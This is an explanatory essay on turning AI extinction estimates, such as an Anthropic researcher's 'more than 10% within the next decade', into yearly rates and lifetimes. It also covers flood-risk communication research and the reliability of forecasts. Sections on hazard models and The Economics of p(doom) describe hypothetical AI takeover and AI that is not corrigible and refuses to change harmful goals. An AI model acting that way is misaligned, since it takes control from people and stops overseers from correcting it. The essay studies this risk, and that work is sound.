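- The harms at each level may not be equally bad. They suggest that a permanent authoritarian takeover might be closer to 100 million deaths than to one million, though both are in the top level.
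- Experts may have concentrated on whichever harm was easiest to measure, and may have found it easier to picture a disaster in security than a gradual change in society.

The low threshold also helps explain why these probabilities are much higher than those from the 2022 tournament, where AI experts gave a 0.35% chance, by 2030, of a death toll about 800 times that threshold. The tournament's earlier date and different choice of experts may also explain some of the difference.

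The top level includes outcomes that could be final, such as an existential threat to humanity. Estimating a lifetime from the study would require knowing what share of the catastrophes would end in extinction, which the experts were not asked. A 4.7% yearly chance of catastrophe would give humanity a mean lifetime of about 2,100 years if that share were one in 100, and about 207,000 years if it were one in 10,000.

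## "More than 10% within the next decade": AI extinction estimates as yearly rates

Few of the catastrophes in the Delphi study would end humanity. In September 2026, a senior researcher at Anthropic, a leading AI company, estimated the probability that AI will kill everyone. The estimate covers a specific period, so we can convert it into a yearly rate and then an expected lifetime. As with the tournament's forecasts, however, that lifetime depends almost entirely on what happens after the forecast period.

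### What Coxon and Hubinger wrote

On 8 September, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years training AI models there and at OpenAI. He accused both companies of racing towards AI that can improve itself, and wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Two days later the post had more than 150 million views, according to the Fortune commentary *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* (Forlini, 2026).

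Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI act as people intend), replied that Coxon was right: "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human. A third Anthropic researcher, Samuel Marks, wrote that human extinction or something similarly bad "could happen in the next few years". Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quoted all three.

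Only Hubinger gave a probability. Coxon and Marks said how soon extinction could happen. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* pointed out that Hubinger's estimate was personal, not a company forecast or a measurement.

### How "the next decade" became "by 2030"

Coxon's "end of the decade" means about 2030, while Hubinger's "next decade" most naturally means the ten years ending in September 2036. Much of the coverage conflated the two periods. Axios opened its report by saying all three researchers had warned that AI could destroy humans "this decade", and Raw Story's *AI whistleblowers sound blaring alarm for end-of-decade doom* (2026) repeated this.

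Other writers also gave the probability the wrong time span. Chen (2026), in the headline *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon*, attributed Hubinger's estimate to Coxon and attached Coxon's date to it, although the article quotes Hubinger's time span correctly. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quoted Hubinger accurately but a few lines later restated his estimate as a greater than 10% chance "by 2030". The local news site SFist correctly wrote "within 10 years" in its headline.

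Changing the deadline from ten years to 2030 more than doubles the yearly rate. A 10% chance over ten years is 1.05% a year. The end of 2030 is only 4.3 years after Hubinger's post, and a 10% chance over that period is 2.4% a year. (If "by 2030" means before 2030 begins, the rate is 3.1%.) At 2.4% a year, the chance of extinction over the full ten years would be 22%, more than twice the figure Hubinger gave.

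If Hubinger's 10% were spread evenly over the ten years, the chance of extinction before the end of 2030 would be 4.4%. But he gave no breakdown by year, so his estimate for that period could be anywhere from near zero to nearly the full ten-year figure.

Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* kept the ten-year period in its headline, but a joke underneath put the odds at slightly worse than the New York Jets' chance of reaching the playoffs in 2026. The joke compares a ten-year probability with a one-season probability. A team with a 10% chance each season has a 65% chance of reaching the playoffs at least once in ten seasons.

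Hubinger's estimate is also a lower bound, "more than 10%", so even if the hazard were constant, it would set only an upper limit on the mean lifetime. A constant hazard of exactly 10% per decade gives a mean of 95 years, while 30% per decade gives 28 years.

### A model in which AI arrives once

The hazard is probably not constant. In a follow-up post quoted in Fox LA's *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'*, Hubinger said that the risk from present models is low and that he was worried about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. The danger he described is a transition risk, because it comes mostly from an event that has not happened yet. Coxon told WIRED that colleagues had called the next year or two "crunch time for humanity", according to Gonzales (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Quits*.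 They may have meant that the key decisions would fall in that period, rather than the disaster itself, but in either case they were not describing a danger that stays constant for centuries.

A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose advanced AI arrives at a constant hazard of 0.1 a year, so the average wait is ten years. When it arrives, there is a 15% chance that it kills everyone. If it doesn't, the danger from AI is over. The survival curve is

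S(t) = 0.85 + 0.15 × exp(−0.1t)

The 0.85 is the share of futures in which AI arrives safely. In the other 15%, humanity survives only until AI arrives, so fewer of those futures remain as time passes.

In the arrival model, AI has a 63% chance of arriving within ten years and a 15% chance of causing extinction if it arrives, so the ten-year risk is 9.5%. A constant hazard of 10% per decade gives almost the same risk, and no forecaster could reliably tell the two apart. But the chance of surviving a century is 35% under the constant hazard and 85% under the arrival model. The mean lifetime is 95 years under the constant hazard and infinite under the arrival model, because in that model humanity has an 85% chance of never going extinct.

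In reality other dangers would end them eventually. If those dangers add up to 0.1% a year, the mean lifetime is about 850 years. If the only other danger is natural extinction, at the limit of 1 in 87,000 a year from the survival record, the mean is about 74,000 years. The mean then depends mostly on the risks from asteroids, wars and diseases, even though the forecast was about AI.

The models also differ in what people would learn by surviving the first ten years. Under a constant hazard of known size, they would learn nothing, and the next decade would carry another 10% risk. In the arrival model, they would learn whether advanced AI had arrived. The risk would be over if it had, and otherwise the next ten years would again carry a 9.5% risk. Seen from today, the average risk for the second decade is 3.9%.

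Many combinations of how soon AI arrives and how dangerous it is produce the same ten-year risk. The next table assumes that if AI has not arrived after ten years, its yearly chance of arriving stays the same.

| Chance that AI arrives within ten years | Chance that its arrival kills everyone | Extinction risk within ten years | Chance of surviving 100 years | Chance of surviving for ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
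| 100% | 10% | 10% | 90% | 90% |
| 50% | 20% | 10% | 80% | 80% |
| 20% | 50% | 10% | 55% | 50% |
| 10% | 100% | 10% | 35% | 0% |

The bottom row is the constant-hazard model. Extending 10% per decade into the future therefore means assuming that advanced AI will probably take a long time to arrive and will certainly kill everyone when it does. Someone could believe that, but it doesn't fit Hubinger's views well. He thinks self-improvement is happening faster than expected, and he put the risk only at "more than 10%".

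### Risks that last or grow after arrival

The arrival model is optimistic in one respect, since it ends all danger from AI after a single test. Companies might go on building more powerful systems, each with its own chance of disaster, or criminals might use AI to make weapons. Suppose that a safe arrival leaves a lasting extinction hazard of r a year. The average wait for AI is ten years, after which there is an 85% chance of a further 1/r years on average:

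mean lifetime = 10 + 0.85/r

With a lasting hazard of 0.1% a year, the mean is 860 years. With 1% a year, it is 95 years, the same as for the constant hazard. A transition risk therefore does not guarantee a long future. Someone who accepts the model still has to estimate the risk that remains after the transition, which affects the mean far more than the 15% does.

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner examined several possible hazards. They measured humanity's expected lifespan starting from an AI takeover, when AI makes the most important decisions and people can no longer interfere. The simplest bad case is an AI that does not care about humans at all. It uses the energy and materials people need, so the expected lifespan after the takeover is zero.

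In other cases, the danger comes later. An AI might have a goal that leaves out something people need, such as fresh water, but it may not be able to stop supplying it until someone, or the AI itself, invents the technology to do so. Survival is then certain until the invention and impossible afterwards. If the invention comes 50 years after the takeover, the expected lifespan is 50 years. A ten-year forecast made at the takeover would put the risk at zero, and no constant yearly rate would describe the danger.

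The hazard could also rise gradually. Growiec and Prettner consider an AI that makes the economy grow very fast and, because its goals are fixed, ignores side effects such as pollution or more dangerous weapons. In one version, the hazard increases with the logarithm of consumption. Consumption grows exponentially at a rate g, so the hazard rises in a straight line, and after t years it is εgt. Here ε measures how strongly consumption adds to the danger, and consumption starts at the subsistence level. The accumulated hazard is the triangle under that line, εgt²/2. The survival curve, exp(−εgt²/2), has the shape of half a bell curve, and the area under it is

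expected lifespan = √(π / 2εg)

If the risk in the first ten years after the takeover is 10%, as in the other models, the yearly hazard starts at zero and rises by about 0.21 percentage points each year. The expected lifespan is 27 years, and the chance of surviving a century is 1 in 38,000. Doubling the growth rate would shorten the expected lifespan to 19 years.

In a milder version, the hazard rises towards a ceiling. It reaches half the ceiling in about 32 years if the economy again starts from subsistence and grows 30% a year, given the researchers' choice of speed. If the ceiling is 1% a year, the expected lifespan is about 130 years, slightly more than under a constant 1%, because the hazard is lower in the early years.

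| Model | Risk within 10 years | Chance of surviving 100 years | Mean lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 10% | 35% | 95 years |
| AI arrives once, then no risk | 9.5% | 85% | Infinite |
| AI arrives once, then 0.1% a year | 9.8% | 78% | 860 years |
| AI arrives once, then 1% a year | 12.5% | 35% | 95 years |
| Hazard rises steadily after a takeover | 10% | 0.003% | 27 years |

The lifetime in the bottom row starts at the takeover, while those in the other rows start today. To measure it from today, one would have to add the wait for a takeover and allow for the chance that none ever happens.

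### Immediate and delayed doom

*The Economics of p(doom)* also divides p(doom) into four steps. Transformative AI, which can do every economically valuable task better than people, arrives within a given period with probability p₁. It takes over with probability p₂, and its goals are misaligned from the start with probability p₃. Even if they are well aligned at first, there is a probability p₄ that the AI is not corrigible, meaning that it won't change its goals when they turn out to be harmful. Growiec and Prettner assume that this eventually leads to doom as well:

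p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

If all four probabilities are 50%, p(doom) is 18.75%, of which 12.5 points come from AI that is misaligned from the start and 6.25 from AI that goes wrong later. If AI is instead certain to arrive, with a 30% chance of taking over, a 30% chance of being misaligned and a 50% chance of not being corrigible, the total is almost the same, at 19.5%. But more than half of it now comes from AI that goes wrong later, and a ten-year forecast could miss most of that risk.

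The researchers matched these two examples to public estimates by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. They stress that the four inputs are their own illustrations, and they knew of no expert who had given separate probabilities for the steps.

The timing affects how much risk might be worth taking. Growiec and Prettner imagine a planner who weighs faster growth under AI against extinction. With growth of 30% a year instead of 1.75%, a discount rate of 3% and fairly strong aversion to risk, the planner would accept certain extinction only if it came at least 196 years after the takeover. The same planner would accept at most a 0.28% chance of immediate extinction. (The paper's text has 0.0028%, but its table gives 0.0028 as a proportion, so the percentage is a hundred times higher.)

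If the value of extra consumption declined more slowly, as in the logarithmic formula economists often use, the limits would be 42 years and 45%. The arrival model's 15% risk would then be acceptable, whereas under the first set of assumptions it would be more than 50 times too high. Growiec and Prettner prefer the first set because it fits most studies of individual behaviour, but they admit that nobody knows how well such studies apply to extinction risk.

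### What a delay does

Coxon called for a coordinated slowdown and suggested that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on making models more capable, according to The Rundown AI's *Anthropic exit raises doubts about its safety message*. In the arrival model, a ten-year ban that worked would cut the extinction risk over those ten years from 9.5% to zero. If nothing else changed, the ban would only postpone the risk, because AI would still arrive afterward with the same 15% chance of killing everyone.

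Suppose other dangers add up to 0.1% a year. The ban would lengthen the mean lifetime by only about a year and a half, since 15% of futures would gain ten years each. It would matter more to people now alive, who would have ten years without the danger from AI. If researchers used the time to reduce the chance of extinction on arrival from 15% to 10%, the mean lifetime would rise by about 50 years.

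A partial slowdown in AI development can make the yearly conversion especially misleading. If AI has a 15% chance of eventually killing everyone, regardless of when it arrives, lengthening the average wait for it from 10 to 20 years would lower the ten-year risk from 9.5% to 5.9%. At a constant hazard, those risks convert to mean lifetimes of 100 and 164 years, even though the eventual risk is still 15%. So a forecaster who lowers a ten-year estimate may have become more hopeful about safety, or may just expect AI to take longer.

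### What an estimate has to include

An AI estimate needs a clearly defined event before anyone can convert it to a yearly rate. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) explains that "doom" can mean human extinction, the collapse of civilization or a loss of human control over society. Only extinction necessarily ends humanity's lifetime. Hubinger's event is fairly clear, since he wrote of killing all humans, though GDN Online noted that he did not explain how it might happen. Some headlines made it less clear. Read literally, CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) gives the probability that AI will be able to kill everyone, which is a weaker claim than the same probability that it will do so. The headline also left out the ten-year period.

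The deadline attached to an estimate can change the yearly rate severalfold. If the rate never changes, a 20% chance within ten years is 2.2% a year, with a mean lifetime of 45 years, while a 20% chance by 2100 is 0.3% a year, with a mean of about 330 years. A 20% chance with no date can't be converted to a yearly rate.

It should also be clear which policies the estimate assumes. The SFist article *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* (Maxwell, 2026) described Hubinger's 10% as the risk "without proper safeguards", but Hubinger's post contains no such condition. If the risk were 10% without safeguards, and governments had an even chance of imposing safeguards that cut it to 2%, the overall risk would be 6%.

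Finally, some estimates apply only if AI reaches a given level of power. In the arrival model, the chance of extinction is 15% given that advanced AI arrives, but 9.5% within ten years, because advanced AI may not arrive by then. The title of a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is also a conditional claim. Someone who fully accepted it, but thought there was a 50% chance that nobody would ever build superintelligence, would have a p(doom) of 50%.

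### Testing the public figures

Many people first came across p(doom) that September. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) described an online panic as millions discovered that AI researchers talk about odds of 10%, 20% or far more. The table shows several p(doom) estimates, with the event and dates as reported. The estimates by Amodei, Musk, Hinton and Yampolskiy are taken from Scribner, Yudkowsky's from Shendruk, and that of Metaculus, a forecasting website, from *The Economics of p(doom)*.

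| Estimate by | Figure | Event | Dates | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger | More than 10% | AI kills all humans | Next ten years | More than 1.05% |
| Metaculus users | About 3% | AI causes extinction or near-extinction | By 2100 | 0.04% |
| Dario Amodei | 10–25% | "Catastrophic outcome" | None | None |
| Elon Musk | About 20% | "Doom" | None | None |
| Geoffrey Hinton, AI pioneer | 10–20% | "Doom" | None | None |
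| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety researcher | 99.99% | "Doom" | None | None |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | More than 95% | Human extinction | None | None |

Only the first two estimates can be converted to yearly rates, and neither comes with an explicit assumption about policy. The others may have been given with dates or definitions elsewhere, but the numbers were quoted without them. The event attached to a number can also differ between articles. Scribner described Amodei's 10–25% as the chance of a catastrophic outcome, while Shendruk listed the same range under p(doom), defined as human extinction.

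The numbers themselves also vary between sources. Musk's estimate is about 20% in Scribner, 10–30% in Shendruk and 10–20% in *The Economics of p(doom)*. *The Economics of p(doom)* puts Hinton's at 50%, but he told CNN in August 2026 that it was 10–20%, and that anyone who gives such a probability is "just making a wild guess". He may have changed his mind, or he may have been answering a different question. Scribner gives no percentage to convert for Yann LeCun, another AI pioneer, only his view that AI doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust.

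Even the two usable estimates are hard to compare as yearly rates, because Hubinger's covers ten years and the Metaculus users' covers about 74. His yearly rate is at least 25 times as high as theirs. But if the danger from AI is a single transition that will be over within a decade, spreading 3% across the rest of the century makes the yearly risk look much smaller than it would be during the transition. In that case it is fairer to compare the total probabilities, and 10% is only a little over three times 3%. The Metaculus figure may also be too low, because forecasters lose no points for wrongly predicting that humanity will survive.

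## The 100-year flood: how people understand yearly odds

The AI estimates of September 2026 reached millions of people who had little practice reading yearly odds. Flood warnings offer better evidence of how the public understands such numbers. For about half a century, Americans have heard flood risk described both as yearly odds and as a waiting time, and researchers have tested which wording people understand and which makes them act.

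At a particular place, a flood at least as large as the "100-year flood" has a 1% chance of happening in any given year. The American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE, 2026) puts the chance of at least one such flood at about 26% over a 30-year mortgage and roughly 63% over 100 years. At a constant 1% a year, only 37% of centuries have exactly one, although the name suggests that every century does. Another 37% have none, and 26% have two or more.

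### Why US agencies changed the wording

The term "100-year flood" comes from insurance regulation and wasn't designed as a warning. According to *We had a "100-year flood" two years in a row*, from the US Geological Survey (USGS), the US government chose the 1% flood in the 1960s as the standard for its National Flood Insurance Program because it seemed a fair balance between protecting the public and avoiding overly strict regulation. Congress adopted the phrase in the 1970s to define who had to buy flood insurance, as Hersher (2023) reported for NPR.

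USGS and other agencies now encourage people to say "1-percent annual exceedance probability flood" instead of "100-year flood", because the older term can confuse or mislead people unfamiliar with flood science. ("Exceedance" means that a flood reaches or passes a given size.) According to the USGS guide to recurrence intervals, return periods make it easier to compare the severity of two floods, while a yearly percentage helps people remember that a rare flood doesn't make another one less likely soon afterwards.

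Readers can also misread the new term. In the same guide, USGS writes the probability as a fraction, so a "0.2 AEP flood" has a 20% chance each year and is a 5-year flood. Elsewhere USGS describes the 500-year flood as having an AEP of 0.2 percent. A reader who misses the word "percent" will be wrong by a factor of 100.

In LevittownNow's *Hydrologist Explains Term '100-Year Flood'* (2021), the hydrologist Robert Mace said that many floodplain managers want to drop the term "100-year flood," but that people generally don't have a good sense of risk expressed as a probability either.

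### Common misreadings

Mace's main example of confusion is the belief that a house flooded this year is safe for the next 99 years. If the yearly chance is 1%, it is still 1% the year after a flood.

Other people mistake the return period for a schedule. Over 98 years on the Embarras River in Illinois, the gaps between "10-year floods" averaged about ten years but ranged from 4 to 28, according to USGS. In 1,000 years of records, USGS would expect about ten 100-year floods, some 15 years apart or less and others 150 years apart or more.

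The term also applies to one place, which people can forget when the news reports one "100-year flood" after another. In western Washington, at least one of the rivers draining to Puget Sound has a 100-year flood about every four and a half years, according to a USGS fact sheet. If the rivers flooded independently, about 25 of them would be enough to produce that rate. But the floods cluster because the largest ones all come from the same kind of storm, a narrow band of very moist air from the Pacific.

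Some people seem to read a long return period as "never". *Insights into Flood Risk Misperceptions of Homeowners in the Dutch River Delta* reports a survey in flood-prone parts of the Netherlands. Almost 15% of respondents chose zero when given categories of probability, while 28% answered that a flood would never reach their home when asked for a return period instead. The risk in those areas is not zero, despite the country's excellent flood defences.

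### Return periods against percentages

Margaret Grounds, Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn of the University of Washington tested the first two misreadings in *Expressing Flood Likelihood* (2017). They suspected that a return period makes people feel a flood is "due" when there hasn't been one for a while, and unlikely right after one.

The American Meteorological Society's *With Floods or Baseball, It's a Game of Percentages* describes two experiments on how people judge the chance of a flood. In the first, 243 college students saw a diagram of flood levels for an imaginary creek. One group's diagram gave return periods, another's gave yearly percentages, and a third's had only the letters A, B and C. Within each group, half the students were told that a flood at the 10-year level had happened the year before, and half were told that the last one was ten years ago. The students then marked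 on an unnumbered line how likely they thought another flood was. The second experiment, with 803 people online, tested the same idea under tighter controls.

In both experiments, people who saw return periods thought a flood was more likely if none had happened recently, while people who saw only letters thought it was less likely. Those who saw percentages were the least affected by when the last flood happened, and in the larger experiment they showed neither bias.

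The letters group may not have been making a mistake. Someone who doesn't know how often a creek floods can reasonably treat a flood last year as evidence that it floods often, just as years without a nuclear war are evidence that its unknown yearly rate is low. But once people know that the chance of a flood is 10% a year, the date of the last one should make no difference.

Percentages did not remove every error. The people who saw them still overestimated the risk, though by less than the other groups did.

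People who are given the odds as a percentage can still think that a recent flood makes the next one less likely. In a flood-insurance game in *Broad Bracketing for Low Probability Events* (Chaudhry, Hand and Kunreuther, 2020), players knew that the chance of a flood was 1% in every round. Insurance purchases still fell by about seven percentage points right after a flood in the fourth round. They barely fell after a flood in the eleventh round, so the effect may depend on what people have already seen.

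### How people add up a risk over time

People who are given a yearly percentage have to work out the risk over a longer period themselves, and many do this badly. In *Cumulative risk judgments and choice*, De La Maza, Azevedo and colleagues asked people in an online survey to judge the chance of at least one flood over many years. The answers fell into two clusters, one far too low and the other moderately too high. The average of all the answers could therefore look fairly accurate even if hardly anyone was close to the right figure.

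The people who underestimated the risk also made riskier choices. De La Maza and colleagues concluded that giving only the annual risk could expose people to harm they would not accept if fully informed. They recommend also stating the cumulative risk, which takes almost no effort.

Describing risks over longer periods is an old idea. In 1978 Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein applied it to driving, where the tiny risk of each trip adds up over a lifetime. If the chance of dying were 1 in 4 million per trip, for example, it would be about 1% over 40,000 trips.

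### Worry

How much people worry about a risk can change separately from how well they understand it. *The Role of the Affect and Availability Heuristics in Risk Communication* (Keller, Siegrist and Gutscher, 2006) reports two studies in which people saw more danger when the information covered a longer period, such as 30 years, than when it covered one year. In a third study, people who had looked at photographs of houses in a flooded region perceived more risk than a control group. The photographs did not show how often floods happen, so they increased worry without improving understanding.

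The 30-year figure, 26%, is harder to judge. If people underestimate how a 1% yearly chance builds up, it corrects that mistake. But it also sounds more alarming simply because 26 is a bigger number than 1.

Bell and Tobin (2007), in *Efficient and Effective?*, interviewed residents of flood-prone Wimberley, Texas, from inside and outside the official floodplains. They asked about residents' uncertainty, need for protection and concern in response to each of four descriptions of flood risk: a 100-year flood, a 1% chance in any year, a 26% chance in 30 years, and a flood map. According to Focus on Floods, the 1% wording conveyed the uncertainty better than "100-year flood" but did less to motivate people to prepare.

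This appears to conflict with Grounds, LeClerc and Joslyn, who found that percentages conveyed the risk without significantly reducing concern. But their participants rated their concern for the residents of an imaginary place, while the people of Wimberley were thinking about their own homes.

The Wimberley residents also had trouble with the 26% description and preferred concrete references such as the map. That result may not hold everywhere, since in a later survey of floodplain homeowners in two New York state towns, the 26% wording did better than the other two verbal descriptions on understanding and persuasion taken together. Interpretations still varied greatly between people, and experience of floods affected their behaviour more than any wording did.

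### Action

The best evidence about how people act comes from the six experiments by Chaudhry and colleagues. In most of them, players decided in each of 15 rounds whether to pay a small, certain cost or take a 1% chance of a large loss. Some saw the 1% figure, and others saw the 26% chance of at least one loss in 30 rounds. One player in 100, chosen at random, received real money based on the outcome, up to about $95.

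| Experiment | Participants | Chose protection when shown the one-year figure | Increase when shown the 30-year figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble with no mention of floods | 1,076 | 58% | 11.7 points |
| Flood insurance | 2,076 | 62% | 15.2 points |
| Flood insurance, with earnings carried over between rounds | 1,051 | 56% | 12.5 points |
| Flood insurance, with people from flood-prone US counties | 1,019 | 72% | 5.7 points |
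| Flood insurance, comparing five time periods | 1,081 | 56% | 17.3 points |

These figures are from the first round, but the effect lasted through all 15 rounds, except among people from flood-prone counties, for whom it disappeared in the round right after a flood.

The effect was also smaller in that group from the start, perhaps because so many of them bought insurance anyway. They are the most like the people flood warnings are meant for, so the 5.7 points may be a better guide than the larger effects to what a change of wording can achieve.

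The 30-year figure can persuade people to buy poor-value insurance as well as good-value insurance, so more purchases don't always mean better decisions. In the second experiment, the insurance cost 450 units of play money and covered a 1% chance of losing 45,000, so the price equalled the average loss. In the third, some players were offered a policy for 1,000 that covered an average loss of 350. Fewer people bought it, but the 30-year figure increased purchases by about as much as it did at the fair price.

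Chaudhry and colleagues also showed some people from the flood-prone counties both the one-year and the 30-year figures. Over all the rounds without a flood, these people bought insurance 68% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw only the one-year figure and 70% for those who saw only the 30-year figure. Part of the effect seems to come from people misjudging the yearly risk when they see only the 30-year figure. The rest remains when people see both, which suggests that they find the 30-year figure useful in itself. The differences are small, though, and the gap between 68% and 70% was no longer clear after the researchers allowed for people's backgrounds.

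The length of the period had surprisingly little effect. When the yearly chance was 1%, telling people of a 5% chance over five years raised purchases by 14 percentage points, and telling them of an 87% chance over 200 years raised purchases by 17. The sixth experiment, with 2,303 people, paired the same probabilities with periods of either 10 or 200 years. People responded less to high probabilities when the period was longer, as they should. But for probabilities below 50%, they behaved much the same for both periods. Yet a 26% chance in ten years is about 3% a year, while a 26% chance in 200 years is 0.15% a year, one-twentieth as much.

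### A rate that doesn't stay at 1%

All these conversions assume the yearly chance stays at 1%. USGS warns that the size of the 100-year flood may change over time, because dams, paved surfaces and long-term changes in climate affect how much water reaches a river.

A severe flood hit Wimberley, Texas, in May 2015, eight years after a hydrologist had modelled the effects of building across the Blanco River's basin. In her model, flooding at this level had a 10% likelihood if the basin became widely urbanised, even with no change in rainfall, according to The Texas Tribune's summary of a New York Times report. If that is a yearly figure, the chance of at least one such flood during a 30-year mortgage would be 96%. Sharif, a researcher quoted by Insurance Journal (2018), said that growing cities across Texas are changing the flood map by adding buildings and car parks.

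However, development usually affects the largest floods less than small ones. According to USGS, the ground before a 100-year flood is often already so wet that rain runs off it as it would off concrete.

If the yearly chance of a flood rises steadily from 1% to 2% over a 30-year mortgage, the chance of at least one flood in that time is 36%, compared with 26% if the yearly chance stays at 1%. The label "100-year flood" would be correct only at the beginning, when the yearly chance is still 1%.

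The estimate of the 100-year flood level can also change even though the river hasn't. USGS recalculates the level as new records come in, and one huge flood can shift it considerably. For the Big Piney River in Missouri, USGS is 90% sure that the level lies between 20.6 and 22.85 feet. The river's flow at the top of that range is about one and a half times its flow at the bottom. When an official raises a flood estimate, the public may need to know whether the danger has grown or scientists have learned more about it. The same question arises when someone doubles their estimate of the yearly risk of nuclear war.

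### What carries over to extinction warnings

None of these experiments tested how people respond to an expected number of years until nuclear war, an AI disaster or human extinction. The closest is *The Effects of “Time” and “Probability” Formats on Risk Perception and Decision‐Making* (2026), which compares average waiting times with yearly probabilities for hazards such as typhoons, medical risks and dangerous jobs. Any conclusions about extinction warnings therefore have to be inferred from more ordinary dangers.

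People probably read expected lifetimes as schedules too, as they do with flood averages. "You have about 35 years" has the same form as "100-year flood", and the headlines that turned Gross's figure into a deadline around 2061 suggest that people make the same mistake with it. With floods, this mistake can make people feel safe or overdue, depending on when the last one was. There is no earlier extinction to count from, so people are more likely to treat the 35 years as a safe period or to expect the world to end when the period is over.

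People can also feel falsely reassured when a deadline passes. In the experiment that compared time periods, Chaudhry and colleagues noticed that people who had seen a 5-year or 10-year figure bought less in the round after that period ended. Some seemed to think they were "in the clear", though the chance of a flood in the next round was still 1%. If 2030 passes without a disaster, people who remember a warning about "the end of the decade" may relax in the same way. Whether they would be right depends on whether the danger came from a transition that is now over.

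Stating a cumulative probability is likely to make an extinction warning more alarming too, but the right period is less obvious. A homeowner can use the length of a mortgage. For nuclear war, Hellman's choice of a child's lifetime is a natural equivalent, if it is reasonable to assume a steady rate over 80 years or more. That assumption is much less reasonable for AI.

The sixth flood experiment also suggests that people may hardly notice which period a probability covers. If they respond to extinction figures as they did to flood figures below 50%, a 10% chance within ten years and a 10% chance by 2100 will sound about equally serious. The format of the number may matter more for extinction than for floods, because switching from percentages to odds enormously changed the public's estimates of extinction risk in the survey linked to the 2022 tournament.

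Hydrologists can also use records of past floods on a river to estimate the odds, publish the range of error and correct the estimate later. The 1% flood estimate is uncertain but based on data, whereas the 2% for nuclear war and the 10% for AI are mostly judgement. Presenting them in the same format as a flood warning may make them seem better founded than they are.

People who have lived through a flood know what it is like, and this also affects how they respond. For *The Role of Affect in Communicating Flood Risks*, Gutscher (2010) interviewed 201 people in Switzerland after the 2005 floods, about half of whom had been directly affected. He concluded that people have difficulty imagining how they would feel in a future disaster, and that appealing to their emotions matters more than giving them figures. He suggested holding unannounced "flood days" to keep memories alive. Nobody has experienced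 extinction. A writer can describe it vividly, but the study with photographs suggests that this could raise the perceived risk whether or not the probability is sound.

The biggest difference between a flood warning and an extinction warning is what a person can do about it. A homeowner can buy flood insurance, move valuables upstairs or leave. Even so, only 17% of the residents most affected by Hurricane Harvey in 2017 had flood insurance, according to an official estimate cited by Chaudhry and colleagues. Insurance against extinction would be useless because nobody would survive to claim it. Most people can respond to an extinction warning only by supporting a policy or pressing those in charge to act. The insurance experiments did not measure either response.

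Ceola, Palazzoli and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Flood Preparedness and Risk Perception After Extreme Events*, found that about 70% of the people they surveyed in Italy had taken no steps to adapt to floods. Clear visual messages about the risk increased people's awareness and their support for climate policies. But those policies address a danger that Italians have already seen, and voters can judge after the next flood whether the measures worked.

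## Should governments use AI extinction probabilities?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) conclude that governments should not rely on AI extinction estimates at all. They don't object to forecasting as research, or to companies using forecasts for their own decisions. But they think a democratic state owes its citizens a justification they can examine before it limits their freedom. If it stopped companies from releasing AI models openly, for example, it would have to explain the estimate to everyone who benefits from those models. It would have far less evidence to show them than a government that asks people to pay for flood defences and can point to the river's records.

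### No records and no theory

Insurers estimate a driver's risk of an accident from the records of similar drivers. Their estimates may vary by about 20% depending on which drivers they count as similar, which is accurate enough for setting premiums. People have tried to estimate the risk of extinction from AI by comparing it with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these comparisons shows whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it, and those are the main uncertainties.

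A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. Nobody has observed an asteroid impact big enough to cause a global catastrophe, but scientists have observed thousands of small ones and can extrapolate from them. Data from nuclear tests help them work out how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests worldwide. Narayanan and Kapoor know of nothing comparable for AI. Some forecasters assume that human-level AI will need about as much computation as a human brain, but this assumption is much less certain than the physics of asteroids, and it has no bearing on whether people could control such an AI.

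That leaves personal judgement, and the estimates of forecasters in the 2022 tournament differed by a factor of 100 or more. Narayanan and Kapoor found speculation instead of quantitative models in the reasons participants gave. One idea was that an AI might accidentally wipe out humanity by cooling the planet to make its computers run faster.

### Can a track record settle it?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster's past success, which people often trust even without an explanation, need not carry over to a very different task. They give the example of a brilliant election forecaster who announces that aliens will land within a year, which would not convince anyone. They also argue that the usual scoring methods hardly penalise people who exaggerate the probability of rare events.

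In their example, forecasters F and G face events whose true probabilities range evenly from 0 to 100%. F always reports the true probability. G does too, but never reports less than 1%, so G gives a one-in-a-million event a 1% chance. F is clearly better, but the two differ on only one event in 100.

Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster's result is the natural logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. If an event has a true probability p below 1%, F's average advantage over G is

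p ln(p/0.01) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/0.99)

This averages 0.0025 over the rare events and only 0.000025 over all events, while luck shifts individual scores by several tenths. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that each forecaster would need to make around 100 million forecasts for F to have a 95% chance of scoring better. With the Brier score, which uses squared errors, each would need about a trillion.

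The test needs so many questions partly because F and G forecast different events in this example. If they forecast the same events, most of the luck in their scores would cancel out. The difference between their scores would then have a standard deviation of about 0.005 per question, and roughly 100,000 questions would be enough. F and G would give different answers only on the 1,000 or so questions with a true probability below 1%, so a test made up entirely of such rare events would need only about that many.

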